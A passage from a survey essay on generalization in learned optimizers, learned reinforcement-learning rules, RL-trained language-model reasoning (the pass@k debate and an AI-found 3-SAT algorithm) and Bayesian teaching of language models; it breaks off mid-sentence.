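Moudgil and colleagues use runs of between 100 and 2,000 steps, distributed so that half end before step 447. Every run also starts with a new network, so the optimizer is trained much more on the early steps of a network's training than on the later ones, where it is more likely to fail.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, changed this by saving the network at its best point in each run and starting 80 percent of new runs from a saved network. Because these later starts made the outer training unstable, they first trained the optimizer to imitate a hand-designed one, then gradually shifted its objective to reducing the loss. One learned optimizer imitated AdamW and another imitated Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer that orthogonalizes each update to a weight matrix, which evens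 out the update's strength in different directions.

This training took less than 7 GPU-hours and helped both learned optimizers. The table gives the accuracy of two image classifiers on ImageNet photographs. The "plain" optimizer lacks Celo2's output normalization and its orthogonalization step, which resembles Muon's.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
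| Plain, usual training | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Plain, new training | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2, usual training | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2, new training | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The learned optimizers needed stronger random distortion of the training images than AdamW to keep the classifiers from overfitting. In language modeling, the retrained Celo2 beat both AdamW and Muon on models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, it still beat AdamW, but Muon did best. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones do.

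### What happens without tuning

In October, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, reduced the training cost to 0.87 GPU-hours. Their optimizer stores averages $S_h$ of the gradients from separate stretches of the past, and a network with 37,389 parameters decides how to combine them:

$$\Delta\theta = -s\sum_h a_h S_h, \qquad a_h \ge 0, \quad \sum_h a_h = 1.$$

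The scale $s$ lies between 0 and 2, so the network can weight some past gradients more than others, but it cannot produce a direction unrelated to them. It was trained on runs of 160 steps with models of at most 8,450 parameters.

Choi and colleagues then applied it to 12 larger tasks without adjusting it to any of them. In one, the optimizers trained a vision transformer with 4.8 million parameters to sort images into 100 classes.

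| Optimizer | Tuned for this task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VeLO | No | 35.20% |
| AdamW | Yes | 33.49% |
| Choi and colleagues' optimizer | No | 31.15% |
| Adam | No | 25.36% |
| Celo2 | No | 15.88% |

The new optimizer did much better than untuned Adam but worse than a tuned AdamW. Tuning AdamW took 17 training runs and 7.52 GPU-hours, more than eight times as long as training the new optimizer. VeLO did best, but its training included vision transformers, so this task was less novel for it.

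Over all 12 tasks, Celo2 did 6 percent worse than untuned Adam, which is surprising after its success on much larger models. The new optimizer did 5 percent better than untuned Adam. The step size probably explains much of Celo2's failure on the image task. Choi and colleagues used 0.001, whereas Moudgil and colleagues had found 0.000046 best for their own vision transformer. If that explanation is right, Celo2's update rule transfers widely, but only when someone has found a suitable step size.

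Choi and colleagues also report that their optimizer matched Adam on a language model with 109.5 million parameters. Both runs ended with a loss of 7.41, while a far smaller model of the same type reached about 3.4. The larger model therefore seems to have learned little with either optimizer.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, researchers have used outer training to produce a rule for what an agent should learn, while Adam adjusts the agent's weights. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) introduced a rule learned in toy environments that could compete with human-designed algorithms on unseen Atari games. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) reports that such rules still did worse in unseen environments. Its method chose training environments in which the rule fell furthest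 behind another algorithm, and the resulting rule generalized better.

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind scaled up this approach. Their agents make ordinary predictions, such as the value of an action, as well as predictions with no meaning fixed in advance. A separate network, the learned rule, takes in these predictions and the agent's rewards and sets targets for the agent to move toward. Many agents learn under the same rule in different games, and the researchers adjust the rule to improve the agents' performance.

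Disco57, a version of the rule trained on 57 Atari games, also worked in two collections of unfamiliar games. Adding those games to the training produced Disco103, which the researchers tested on three more: a survival game, a dungeon game and a box-pushing puzzle. Oh and colleagues report that their rules beat or came close to the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, even when the observations and actions were quite different from those in training. The rule improved when it was trained in more environments and more varied ones.

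Outside tests have had more mixed results. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used Disco103 to train small agents for 4 million steps on six games. DQN, a standard hand-designed algorithm, did better on four and Disco103 on two. In Breakout, Disco103's agents scored 1.55, barely above the 1.42 of agents that learned under an untrained rule, while DQN's scored 9.18. Breakout is one of the standard Atari games, so it was not new to Disco103. But Gaspard's agents were much smaller than the ones used to train Disco103, received the contents of the console's memory instead of images, and had far less time to learn.

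Gaspard also trained a new rule on 16 games generated by random neural networks. On four other games from the same generator, it closed 96 percent of the gap between random play and DQN. It did less well on the six human-designed games, where it never matched DQN, but it beat an untrained rule on all six, so it had learned something general. The generated games gave a reward at every step and ended after 128 steps, so they offered little practice at working toward a distant goal.

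### Why a gradient helps

For a small step $\eta$ in the direction $-d$, the loss changes approximately as follows:

$$L(\theta - \eta d) \approx L(\theta) - \eta\, g \cdot d.$$

Any update broadly aligned with the gradient, so that $g \cdot d$ is positive, therefore reduces the loss if the step is small enough. This holds for images, text or anything else with a smooth loss. The learned optimizer doesn't need a description of the task, because the gradient supplies that information. After a poor update, the next gradient is computed at the new position, so the optimizer can correct the mistake.

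The one-layer in-context learner that had learned to ignore its third input had no such help. Suppose we instead train a linear model on $y = x_3$ by gradient descent, starting with all weights at zero. If the inputs are independent with a variance of 1 and the loss is the average squared error, the gradient for the third weight starts at −2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight is within 11 percent of its correct value after ten steps, and the model leaves 1.2 percent of the variance unexplained. This works without earlier training on tasks that use the third input, because gradient descent updates every weight by the same formula.

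Because the optimizer uses one formula for all the weights, a large model is also less novel to it than it seems. When Celo2 trains a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, its small network receives 1.3 billion sets of inputs, each of the same form as those from the tiny image classifiers. After normalization, many of these inputs probably resemble ones that occurred in training. So Millidge's claim that a learned function depends on generalizing from its training data can still be true of $f_\phi$, even though the task is entirely new.

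A gradient shows which direction reduces the loss but not how large a step is safe. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, a gradient step multiplies the weight $w$ by $1 - \eta h$, so a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 works well when the curvature $h$ is 5 but makes the weight grow ninefold in magnitude at each step when $h$ is 100. An optimizer can estimate the curvature from how gradients change, but that is harder than following a gradient. Accordingly, Celo's learned step sizes were the part that failed, and Celo2 succeeded on large models only with a step size that people had tuned.

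Reinforcement learning provides a weaker signal, because an agent may get no reward until it has done something right. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tested the learned rule Disco103 on DeepSea, a game in which only one sequence of moves leads to the reward. When the sequence is 12 moves long, random play finds it about once in 4,096 attempts. Disco103 did about as well on this version as two hand-designed algorithms, solving it in 12 of 15 runs while they each solved it in 11. None of the three reliably solved longer versions.

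A shared reward can also hide a decline in an agent's own performance. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) paired an agent trained by Disco103 with a partner that was also learning. In short navigation runs, the team's score rose by 1.07, but when the trained agent was paired with the untrained version of its partner, its score was 0.12 lower than before training. The learned rule did not always make agents depend on the partner they had trained with. In a cooking game, Disco103's agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 2.99 for agents trained by a hand-designed method.

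### How much of the success is the designers'

One could object that the breadth of these optimizers comes from the people who built them, who chose the statistics that the network receives, applied one formula to every weight, and added normalization. When Moudgil and colleagues removed output normalization, the loss of a small language model rose from 3.81 to 3.96. *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) mentions a similar finding from 2022, that building symmetries into learned reinforcement-learning rules made them generalize better.

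A comparison with Muon supports the objection more strongly. Moudgil and colleagues tested a version of Celo2 that differed from Muon only in orthogonalizing the learned network's output instead of ordinary momentum. On a language model with 124 million parameters, Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but its final loss was only 0.0005 lower than Muon's (3.35588 versus 3.35636).

Other experiments show that the learned part can matter a lot. Choi and colleagues fixed the scale of their updates at 1 and compared the learned combination of past gradients with an equal-weighted one. On the vision transformer, all three runs with learned weights finished, while all three with equal weights broke down. Huang and colleagues raised the plain optimizer's accuracy on a vision transformer from 32.1 to 75.2 percent by changing only how they trained the optimizer. But that training included imitating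 AdamW, so some of the gain came indirectly from human design.

Disco103 is a clearer case, because its robustness to the size of rewards depends partly on what it learned to store in memory. Luo multiplied the rewards in Catch, a simple game, by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and agents trained by Disco103 played well across the whole range. When Luo reset Disco103's memory to zero after every update, the agents played well only with factors of 1 or more. Disco103 learned how to use this memory in training, although people had built the memory in. The memory still helped with small rewards when Luo changed the hand-designed way of representing values.

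The objection therefore refutes the idea that outer training alone produces a general optimizer, but it does not show that the learned part contributes nothing or works only on familiar tasks. The designers built in facts that hold for nearly every task, such as the irrelevance of a gradient's overall scale, so training only had to supply the rest.

The tasks also had to vary in the right ways. When Moudgil and colleagues stopped rescaling weights in Celo2's training, the loss on the small language model rose from 3.81 to 4.42, more than it rose when they removed the normalization. This supports the advice to widen training, but people who knew that networks differ in scale supplied the useful variation.

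### Choices that give no gradient

Designers could build similar help into a system for making choices. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number should not change what it chooses, and neither should listing its options in a different order. If the system removes such differences before it chooses, much as Celo2 removes differences in gradient size, more new decisions will resemble those it was trained on.

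The error signal is much harder to reproduce. Someone who accepts one job never learns how the other would have gone, and a decision about a rare disaster may produce no informative outcome for decades. A good outcome is weak evidence of a good choice when luck plays a large part. An agent may also get only one chance at an important decision, whereas an optimizer can make thousands of small mistakes and correct them.

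Coherence does provide an error signal of its own in some cases. For the agent that gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each, the excess over 1 is 0.2, and the agent can treat its square as a loss:

$$(p_{\text{rain}} + p_{\text{no rain}} - 1)^2.$$

The gradient is 0.4 for each probability, so gradient descent lowers both equally until they reach 0.5. The agent can do this without waiting to see tomorrow's weather. But probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.1 and 0.9, would also make the loss zero, so minimizing the loss removes the contradiction without showing which forecast is accurate.

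The agent also has to notice that the two questions concern the same event. Checking many connected propositions for a contradiction can be as hard as the satisfiability problems described earlier. Computing a network's gradient, by contrast, takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. Preferences raise a further difficulty, since the job candidate in the money pump can tell from the lost $60 that something is wrong, but not which of the three preferences to give up.

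## How reasoning trained by reinforcement fares on new problems

A learned optimizer receives a gradient from every new task, but a language model that reasons in writing has no gradient to guide it once its training ends. Its training needs only a score for each finished answer, so developers can use any problem whose answers a computer can check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists correct answers, passed tests, valid proofs and simulator scores among the suitable signals, and names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as models trained this way. Such models often solve problems that are new to them, though researchers disagree about whether the training gave them that ability or only made an existing one easier to see.

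### Training on checkable answers

The model receives a problem and writes several attempts, each with some reasoning and a final answer. A checker gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely. In GRPO, the method mentioned earlier, the push on attempt $i$ is proportional to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

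where $r$ stands for the rewards of all the attempts at that problem. If two of eight succeed, each success gets 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same number, so training strengthens whatever came before a right answer, including steps that contributed nothing.

If all eight attempts fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem once in 100 tries, about 8 percent of groups of eight will include at least one success. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries, only 0.08 percent will. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that a model learns a new action once its training has included enough groups in which that action succeeded. The researchers could calculate the required number of groups before training, and it held across learning rates, optimizers and model sizes.

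### What the weights store

This training mostly instills habits, such as dividing a problem into parts, checking a result and going back after a dead end. In 2025 Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues compared two small models that were learning to solve an arithmetic puzzle through reinforcement learning. A Qwen model, which already checked its work and backtracked now and then, improved much more than a Llama model, which rarely did. When the researchers trained the Llama model on examples of these habits before reinforcement learning, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers.

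The habits therefore seem to start in pretraining, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated how strongly each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced the answers of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, but for simple mathematical questions they almost never did. Instead, they tended to show how to do that sort of calculation, in a formula or a piece of code, and the same documents influenced the answers to different questions that called for the same method. This is good evidence that a model can learn a procedure from text and apply it to new numbers, though the problems were easy and the influence scores are estimates.

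Training only teaches a model a good way to reason, so the model still has to write out its reasoning for each new problem, which might take 10,000 tokens where a direct answer would take 10.

### Many attempts at the same problem

The dispute over new abilities began with a simple comparison. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@k, where $k$ is the number of attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt has

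$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

An invented example with two problems shows why $k$ matters.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt, but much worse with 256 because it no longer produces the approach that occasionally solved problem B.

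Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models from several families. Trained models solved more problems when $k$ was small, but base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On a benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. The base models could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement training makes good reasoning more frequent but doesn't add new kinds of reasoning. By contrast, learning from a stronger model's written solutions raised the whole pass@$k$ curve above the base model's.

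Later work found the same thing in other models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 2.1 points but cut its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training, and reports that the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

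Pass@256 matters to someone with a reliable checker, who can generate 256 answers and keep a correct one. An agent that has to act on its first answer would be much better off with the trained model.

### Replies to the comparison

An early reply was that base models get credit for lucky guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, and by that measure found that training helped at every number of attempts. But luck cannot explain all of the base models' successes. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where it is almost impossible to pass every test by guessing.

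A better reply is that the average can fall even as the model becomes able to solve problems it couldn't solve before. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed a fixed set of problems that the base model had failed to solve in repeated sampling. Some became solvable during ordinary training, including some from a benchmark outside the training data. The paper attributes the overall decline to continued training on problems the model already solves. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's, presumably because the model can still solve such a problem on a later attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) got more consistent gains in pass@256 by having a teacher help with a few problems slightly too hard for the model,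 so that training had some successful attempts to build on.

The stage of training matters too. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Both camps may therefore have been describing the same process at different stages.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both outcomes in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. The most common result was the one Yue and colleagues had reported. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training a Qwen model on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent.

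Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies the Qwen model used before and after training, on 240 questions with 16 responses each. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 percent of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. In one programming problem, all the base responses compared every pair of occurrences directly, while 11 of the 16 trained responses used binary search, which is faster. Sixteen responses are too few to show that a strategy was new, because a strategy the base model used 5 percent of the time would be missing from all 16 in 44 percent of cases.

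The evidence favors a middle position. Reinforcement learning has to start from something the model already does occasionally, which supports Yue and colleagues. But it can make a model reliable at tasks where it used to succeed too rarely to be useful, which a user would reasonably call a new ability.

### New combinations of steps

When a solution has many steps, there is little difference between "rare" and "new". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training perfects small sub-tasks the model can already do, which lets it build long chains of reasoning that the base model never produced. Suppose the base model gets each step right with probability 0.7 and the trained model with probability 0.95, and that one wrong step ruins the solution.

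| Steps in the solution | Base model succeeds | Trained model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 time in 6 | 3 times in 4 |
| 20 | 1 time in 1,250 | 1 time in 3 |
| 100 | 1 time in 3 quadrillion | 1 time in 170 |

The trained model has learned no new kind of step, but the base model could not find the 100-step solution in any realistic number of attempts. Tests on short problems tend to miss this effect because a base model can often find a short solution by chance.

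This argument assumes that a model can combine familiar steps in new ways, and small models often can't. In 2025 Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters. One operation replaced each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and another moved the letters to new positions. The models wrote out the intermediate string before the final one, a simple form of step-by-step reasoning. They were always right on the combinations of operations they had trained on and almost always wrong on others, even some that used only familiar operations. They also did badly on strings of a different length. A little more training on a new combination fixed the failure.

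The models had learned to reproduce chains of steps but not to use each step separately. This fits the sceptical view that a procedure is only as broad as its training. But the models were tiny, trained on a narrow artificial task, and learned from worked examples instead of by reinforcement. They also lacked the habits Gandhi describes, because nothing in the task rewarded detecting a mistake and trying something else.

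### A new algorithm for 3-SAT

Research mathematics is a much harder test of whether large models can combine steps in new ways, because nobody knows the answer beforehand. In early October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that the company's AI had solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given.

The 3-SAT result later that month can be examined more closely. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and an internal Claude model also disproved it with a different algorithm. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input, writing 14 million tokens, or around 10 million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has a machine-checked proof.

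The answer was not in the training data. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) estimates that hundreds if not thousands of published results assumed that no such algorithm exists. It also shows that most of these results still hold, with slightly weaker bounds, under an older hypothesis from 1990. Millidge had argued that a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100 would imitate present-day guesses. In this case, the model found the right answer even though the prevailing guess was wrong.

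Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how the method works. It turns the task of counting a formula's solutions into a sum over a network of $K$ nodes. Every pair of nodes shares a string of bits, and each node $a$ has a table $W_a$ that gives a number for every combination of the strings it shares:

$$Z = \sum_{\text{all strings}} \; \prod_{a=1}^{K} W_a(\text{strings at } a).$$

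If each table holds 1 where the strings satisfy its part of the formula and 0 elsewhere, a product is 1 only when the whole formula is satisfied, so $Z$ is the number of solutions.

With three nodes, $Z$ can be calculated by multiplying three matrices, which fast methods do in fewer steps than trying every string. For larger networks, the algorithm starts from the tests of whether two nodes agree on the string they share. It rewrites groups of these tests as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which is quick to calculate in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and applies the same method to the smaller network.

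Each extra level of this recursion squares the number of nodes the method can handle and multiplies the exponent of the running time, per shared bit, by about $1/\sqrt{2}$. Starting from four nodes, $r$ levels give

$$K = 4^{2^r}, \qquad \text{exponent} \propto 2^{-r/2} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\log K}}.$$

This is why the algorithm's running time contains $\sqrt{\log n}$ and why the algorithm is useless in practice. Eight levels reduce the exponent by a factor of only 16 but require $2^{512}$ nodes. Majdoddin estimates that the original algorithm beats the best existing ones on general 3-SAT problems only above about $2^{2.2 \times 10^{12}}$ variables. An improved version, which Majdoddin developed with Claude models, lowers this threshold to about $2^{8.6 \times 10^{9}}$.

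### What the discovery is evidence for

The algorithm is new, but it draws on a lot of existing mathematics. The 92 references include work on tensor networks, which are networks of tables like the one above, and on octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. When Majdoddin applies one level of the method to four nodes, the crucial step is the eight-square identity, a fact about products of sums of squares that dates from 1818. The model had to find useful tools in distant parts of mathematics, combine them and carry out a long argument without a fatal error. Its training had probably included a lot of similar work. The case is therefore strong evidence that learned reasoning can reach answers far from anything in training, but weaker evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

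It also took a lot of computation after the problem arrived. In another case, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. It produced a new lower bound in the same area, after using 31 million tokens over the two sessions. Trying hundreds of ideas is useful only if the system can tell which ones fail. This is possible in mathematics because a computer can test a conjecture on examples and verify a formal proof. The games in ARC-AGI-3 also show quickly whether a plan has worked.

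Neither case shows how much of the result comes from reinforcement learning and how much from pretraining, because nobody has given the base versions of these models the same problems and the same number of tokens. The illustration with 100 steps suggests that a base model would almost never complete so long an argument, but its numbers are invented.

Fortnow doubts that the successes will extend to everything. He writes on the blog Computational Complexity that he still believes settling P versus NP needs new techniques that AI will not find on its own. He also admits that he has underestimated AI before. In 2022 he thought it would be a long time before an AI system could fill in the details of his informal proofs, but within five years models were finding the proofs themselves.

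### Transfer to problems without a checker

Few important decisions have reference answers to check against, so it matters whether reasoning learned on mathematics and code improves other work. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tested this by training one base model in several ways. One version trained on mathematics with a checker. Another trained on ordinary conversation without reference answers, and a second model scored its responses.

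Transfer between checkable subjects was almost complete. The version trained on mathematics gained 24.4 points on HumanEval, a programming test on which the base model scored 58.5 percent, although its training contained almost no programming. The version trained on conversation gained 23.8 points on the same test. It also scored 79.2 percent on a mathematics benchmark, up from 71.6 percent and about the same as the version trained on mathematics. The gains came partly from better reasoning, not only from tidier answers. On the mathematics benchmark, the share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6 percent to between 19.6 and 21.6 percent.

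If training on conversation improves a model's mathematics as much as training on mathematics does, most of the improvement probably did not come from learning mathematics. It is more likely that each kind of training brought out abilities the base model already had, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Skill at checkable problems also did not transfer reliably to open-ended tasks, where the quality of responses depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

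Cheng and colleagues found transfer even less predictable. They trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training made it better at programming, but not at every task.

They explain this with a simplified model in which a language model first picks a strategy $z$ and then carries it out. Training on problems $x_1, \dots, x_n$ changes the probability of picking $z$ on a new problem $x'$ from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_t$:

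$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c_i},$$

where $c_i$ measures how similar the new problem looks to training problem $x_i$. A strategy that became more common in training also becomes more common on problems that look similar, whether or not it suits them.

Suppose a model can respond to a question either by calculating from the stated facts or by asking for a missing one. On a training problem in mathematics, where all the facts are given, the probability of calculating rises from 0.5 to 0.98. The model then gets a question about a household budget that leaves out the rent, and the similarity $c$ is 0.5. Training has lowered the probability that it asks about the rent from 60 percent to 18 percent, and the rest of the time it calculates carefully from incomplete information. Further training could correct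 the mistake if there were a checker. Otherwise, the developers might not notice it, since the reasoning would look as competent as it does in mathematics.

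## Whether language models taught Bayesian updating apply it elsewhere

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers rewards a right answer regardless of how the model reached it. Developers can instead train a model to imitate a reasoner that handles uncertainty correctly, then test it on other problems. Qiu, Sha and colleagues did this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), using a program that follows Bayes' rule as the reasoner. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether training can teach a model a rule for updating beliefs rather than specific answers.

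### Learning a traveler's preferences

In their task, a language model acts as a booking assistant. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which flight the user chose. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and picks the flight with the highest weighted total. A negative weight means the user prefers low values. Excluding the user whose weights are all 0, there are $5^4 - 1 = 624$ possible users.

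The language models are trained to imitate a program called the Bayesian Assistant, which starts by treating all 624 possible users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently. Suppose the first three flights differ only in price, and the user takes the cheapest. That leaves 374 possible users, of whom 250 like low prices and 124 don't care about price. The assistant then recommends the flight that scores best on the remaining users' average weights.

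After each round, the researchers tested the assistants on 100 new sets of flights. The Bayesian Assistant was right 58 percent of the time after one round and 81 percent after five. Most language models hardly improved. Gemma 2, with nine billion parameters, stayed at 37 percent, barely above the 33 percent expected from guessing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45 to 51 percent. People went from 39 to 47 percent.

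Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models in two ways. In oracle teaching, the model imitated an assistant that knew the user's preferences and was always right. In Bayesian teaching, it imitated the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong guesses. Both methods used 6,240 conversations about flights. They also tested the trained models on hotels, which varied in distance, price, rating and amenities, and on real products from a shopping site, where a user might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL.

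The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations after five rounds. The last column shows the Bayesian Assistant's score for flights and hotels. Such an assistant would be hard to write for shopping, so for that task the column shows the score of a model trained directly on shopping conversations.

| Task | Model | Before teaching | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
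| Flights | Gemma | 37 | 61 | 76 | 81 |
| Flights | Llama | 38 | 62 | 75 | 81 |
| Flights | Qwen | 37 | 53 | 68 | 81 |
| Hotels | Gemma | 37 | 53 | 66 | 81 |
| Hotels | Llama | 41 | 56 | 65 | 81 |
| Hotels | Qwen | 36 | 48 | 59 | 81 |
| Shopping | Gemma | 54 | 61 | 73 | 84 |
| Shopping | Llama | 59 | 63 | 70 | 82 |
| Shopping | Qwen | 43 | 66 | 69 | 81 |

Bayesian teaching closed 89 percent of the gap between Gemma and the standard on flights, 66 percent on hotels and 63 percent on shopping. Much of the improvement therefore transferred, but not all of it. The updating itself probably transferred to some extent, since Gemma's accuracy in shopping rose by 14 points between the first and fifth rounds, compared with 8 before teaching, and Qwen's rose by 10 instead of 1. But Qwen did almost as well in shopping after oracle teaching, so the Bayesian guesses mattered little there.

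### Why guesses can teach more than the truth

Surprisingly, a teacher that is often wrong works better than an oracle that never is. In theory, oracle teaching should also produce Bayesian forecasts, because a model that minimized its log-loss over all the conversations would learn the Bayesian mixture.

But reaching that ideal takes a lot of data. Suppose that after the first round, 60 percent of the remaining users would choose flight 1, 30 percent flight 2 and 10 percent flight 3. In oracle teaching, the "correct" answer is then flight 2 or 3 40 percent of the time, for reasons that aren't in the model's input. The model has to average over many similar conversations to learn that flight 1 is the best guess. The Bayesian Assistant's guess already reflects this averaging, so it depends only on evidence the model also has.

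This can't be the whole explanation, because Qiu and colleagues report no significant improvement from adding more training conversations. They did rule out two simpler explanations. Wrong answers don't help merely by preventing the model from memorizing its training data, because random mistakes should then help too. When the researchers replaced 40 percent of the oracle's answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45 percent. The benefit also didn't depend on the assistant's having the right prior. The trained model reached 71 percent when the assistant started from Gemma's own assumptions about travelers, and 66 percent when it started from the opposite assumptions. Both are far above 37 percent, though the wrong prior did some harm.

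A guess also omits how sure the assistant was. In the example, a perfect imitator would put nearly all its probability on flight 1, even though the correct probability that the user will choose it is 60 percent. Bayesian teaching can therefore produce good recommendations without producing probabilities that an agent could safely bet on.

### Beliefs inside the trained model

A model might give the Bayesian Assistant's answers without tracking the user's preferences as the assistant does. In October, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, using the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained. Their main tests compared the two versions of Gemma on flights.

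The Bayesian-taught model agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 84 percent of the time, and the oracle-taught model 69 percent. When the Bayesian-taught model was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52 percent to the assistant's second choice and 17 percent to its last, compared with 48 and 26 percent for the oracle-taught model. The Bayesian-taught model was more decisive than the assistant, as one would expect from training on guesses, but its uncertainty tracked the assistant's much more closely than the oracle-taught model's did (a correlation of 0.61, against 0.30).

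The researchers looked for beliefs inside the models by training linear probes, which are simple formulas for reading a quantity from a network's internal activity. From about layer 15 of 42 onward, the probes could recover an estimate of the user's preferences. These estimates were closer to the assistant's in the Bayesian-taught model, but the probes also recovered them from the oracle-taught model.

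A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether changing the model's beliefs about a user changed its recommendations. They averaged the internal activity from 500 conversations with users who, for example, strongly preferred low prices, and blended that average into the model's activity during a conversation with someone else. Then they checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief implied it should and stayed the same otherwise. A model unaffected by the inserted belief would score about 50 percent. The Bayesian-taught model scored 77 percent and the oracle-taught model scored 52 percent. Inserting random activity of the same strength had almost no effect.

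The researchers also transferred beliefs between the models. Beliefs from the Bayesian-taught model raised the oracle-taught model's score from 52 to 61 percent, while the reverse transfer lowered the Bayesian-taught model's score from 77 to 61 percent. Better beliefs therefore explain part of the difference, and the rest seems to lie in how each model uses its beliefs. When the researchers fed each model's decoded beliefs into the assistant's formula for choosing a flight, agreement with the assistant rose by only 2 points for the Bayesian-taught model but by 9 for the oracle-taught one, which evidently had not used all its information about the user.

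This is good evidence that Bayesian teaching gave the model more than a habit of producing plausible answers. It is less clear whether the model learned to update step by step. The Bayesian Assistant revises its beliefs after every round, and a network could do the same by passing a running summary forward. Agreement fell from 84 to 56 percent when the researchers left only the connections this method needs, and to 68 percent when they left only those needed to gather all the evidence at once. The model seems to rely more on gathering the evidence at the end, which could matter in a conversation much longer than five rounds. Tsvilodub and colleagues did not test hotels or shopping, so it is unknown whether the same internal beliefs produce the gains there.

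### Forecasts that drift

Good recommendations are compatible with probabilities that clash. One test for a clash uses the martingale property. When the order of the data does not matter, as with tosses of a single coin, a reasoner who has seen $n$ results should give the same forecast for the next result as for any later one:

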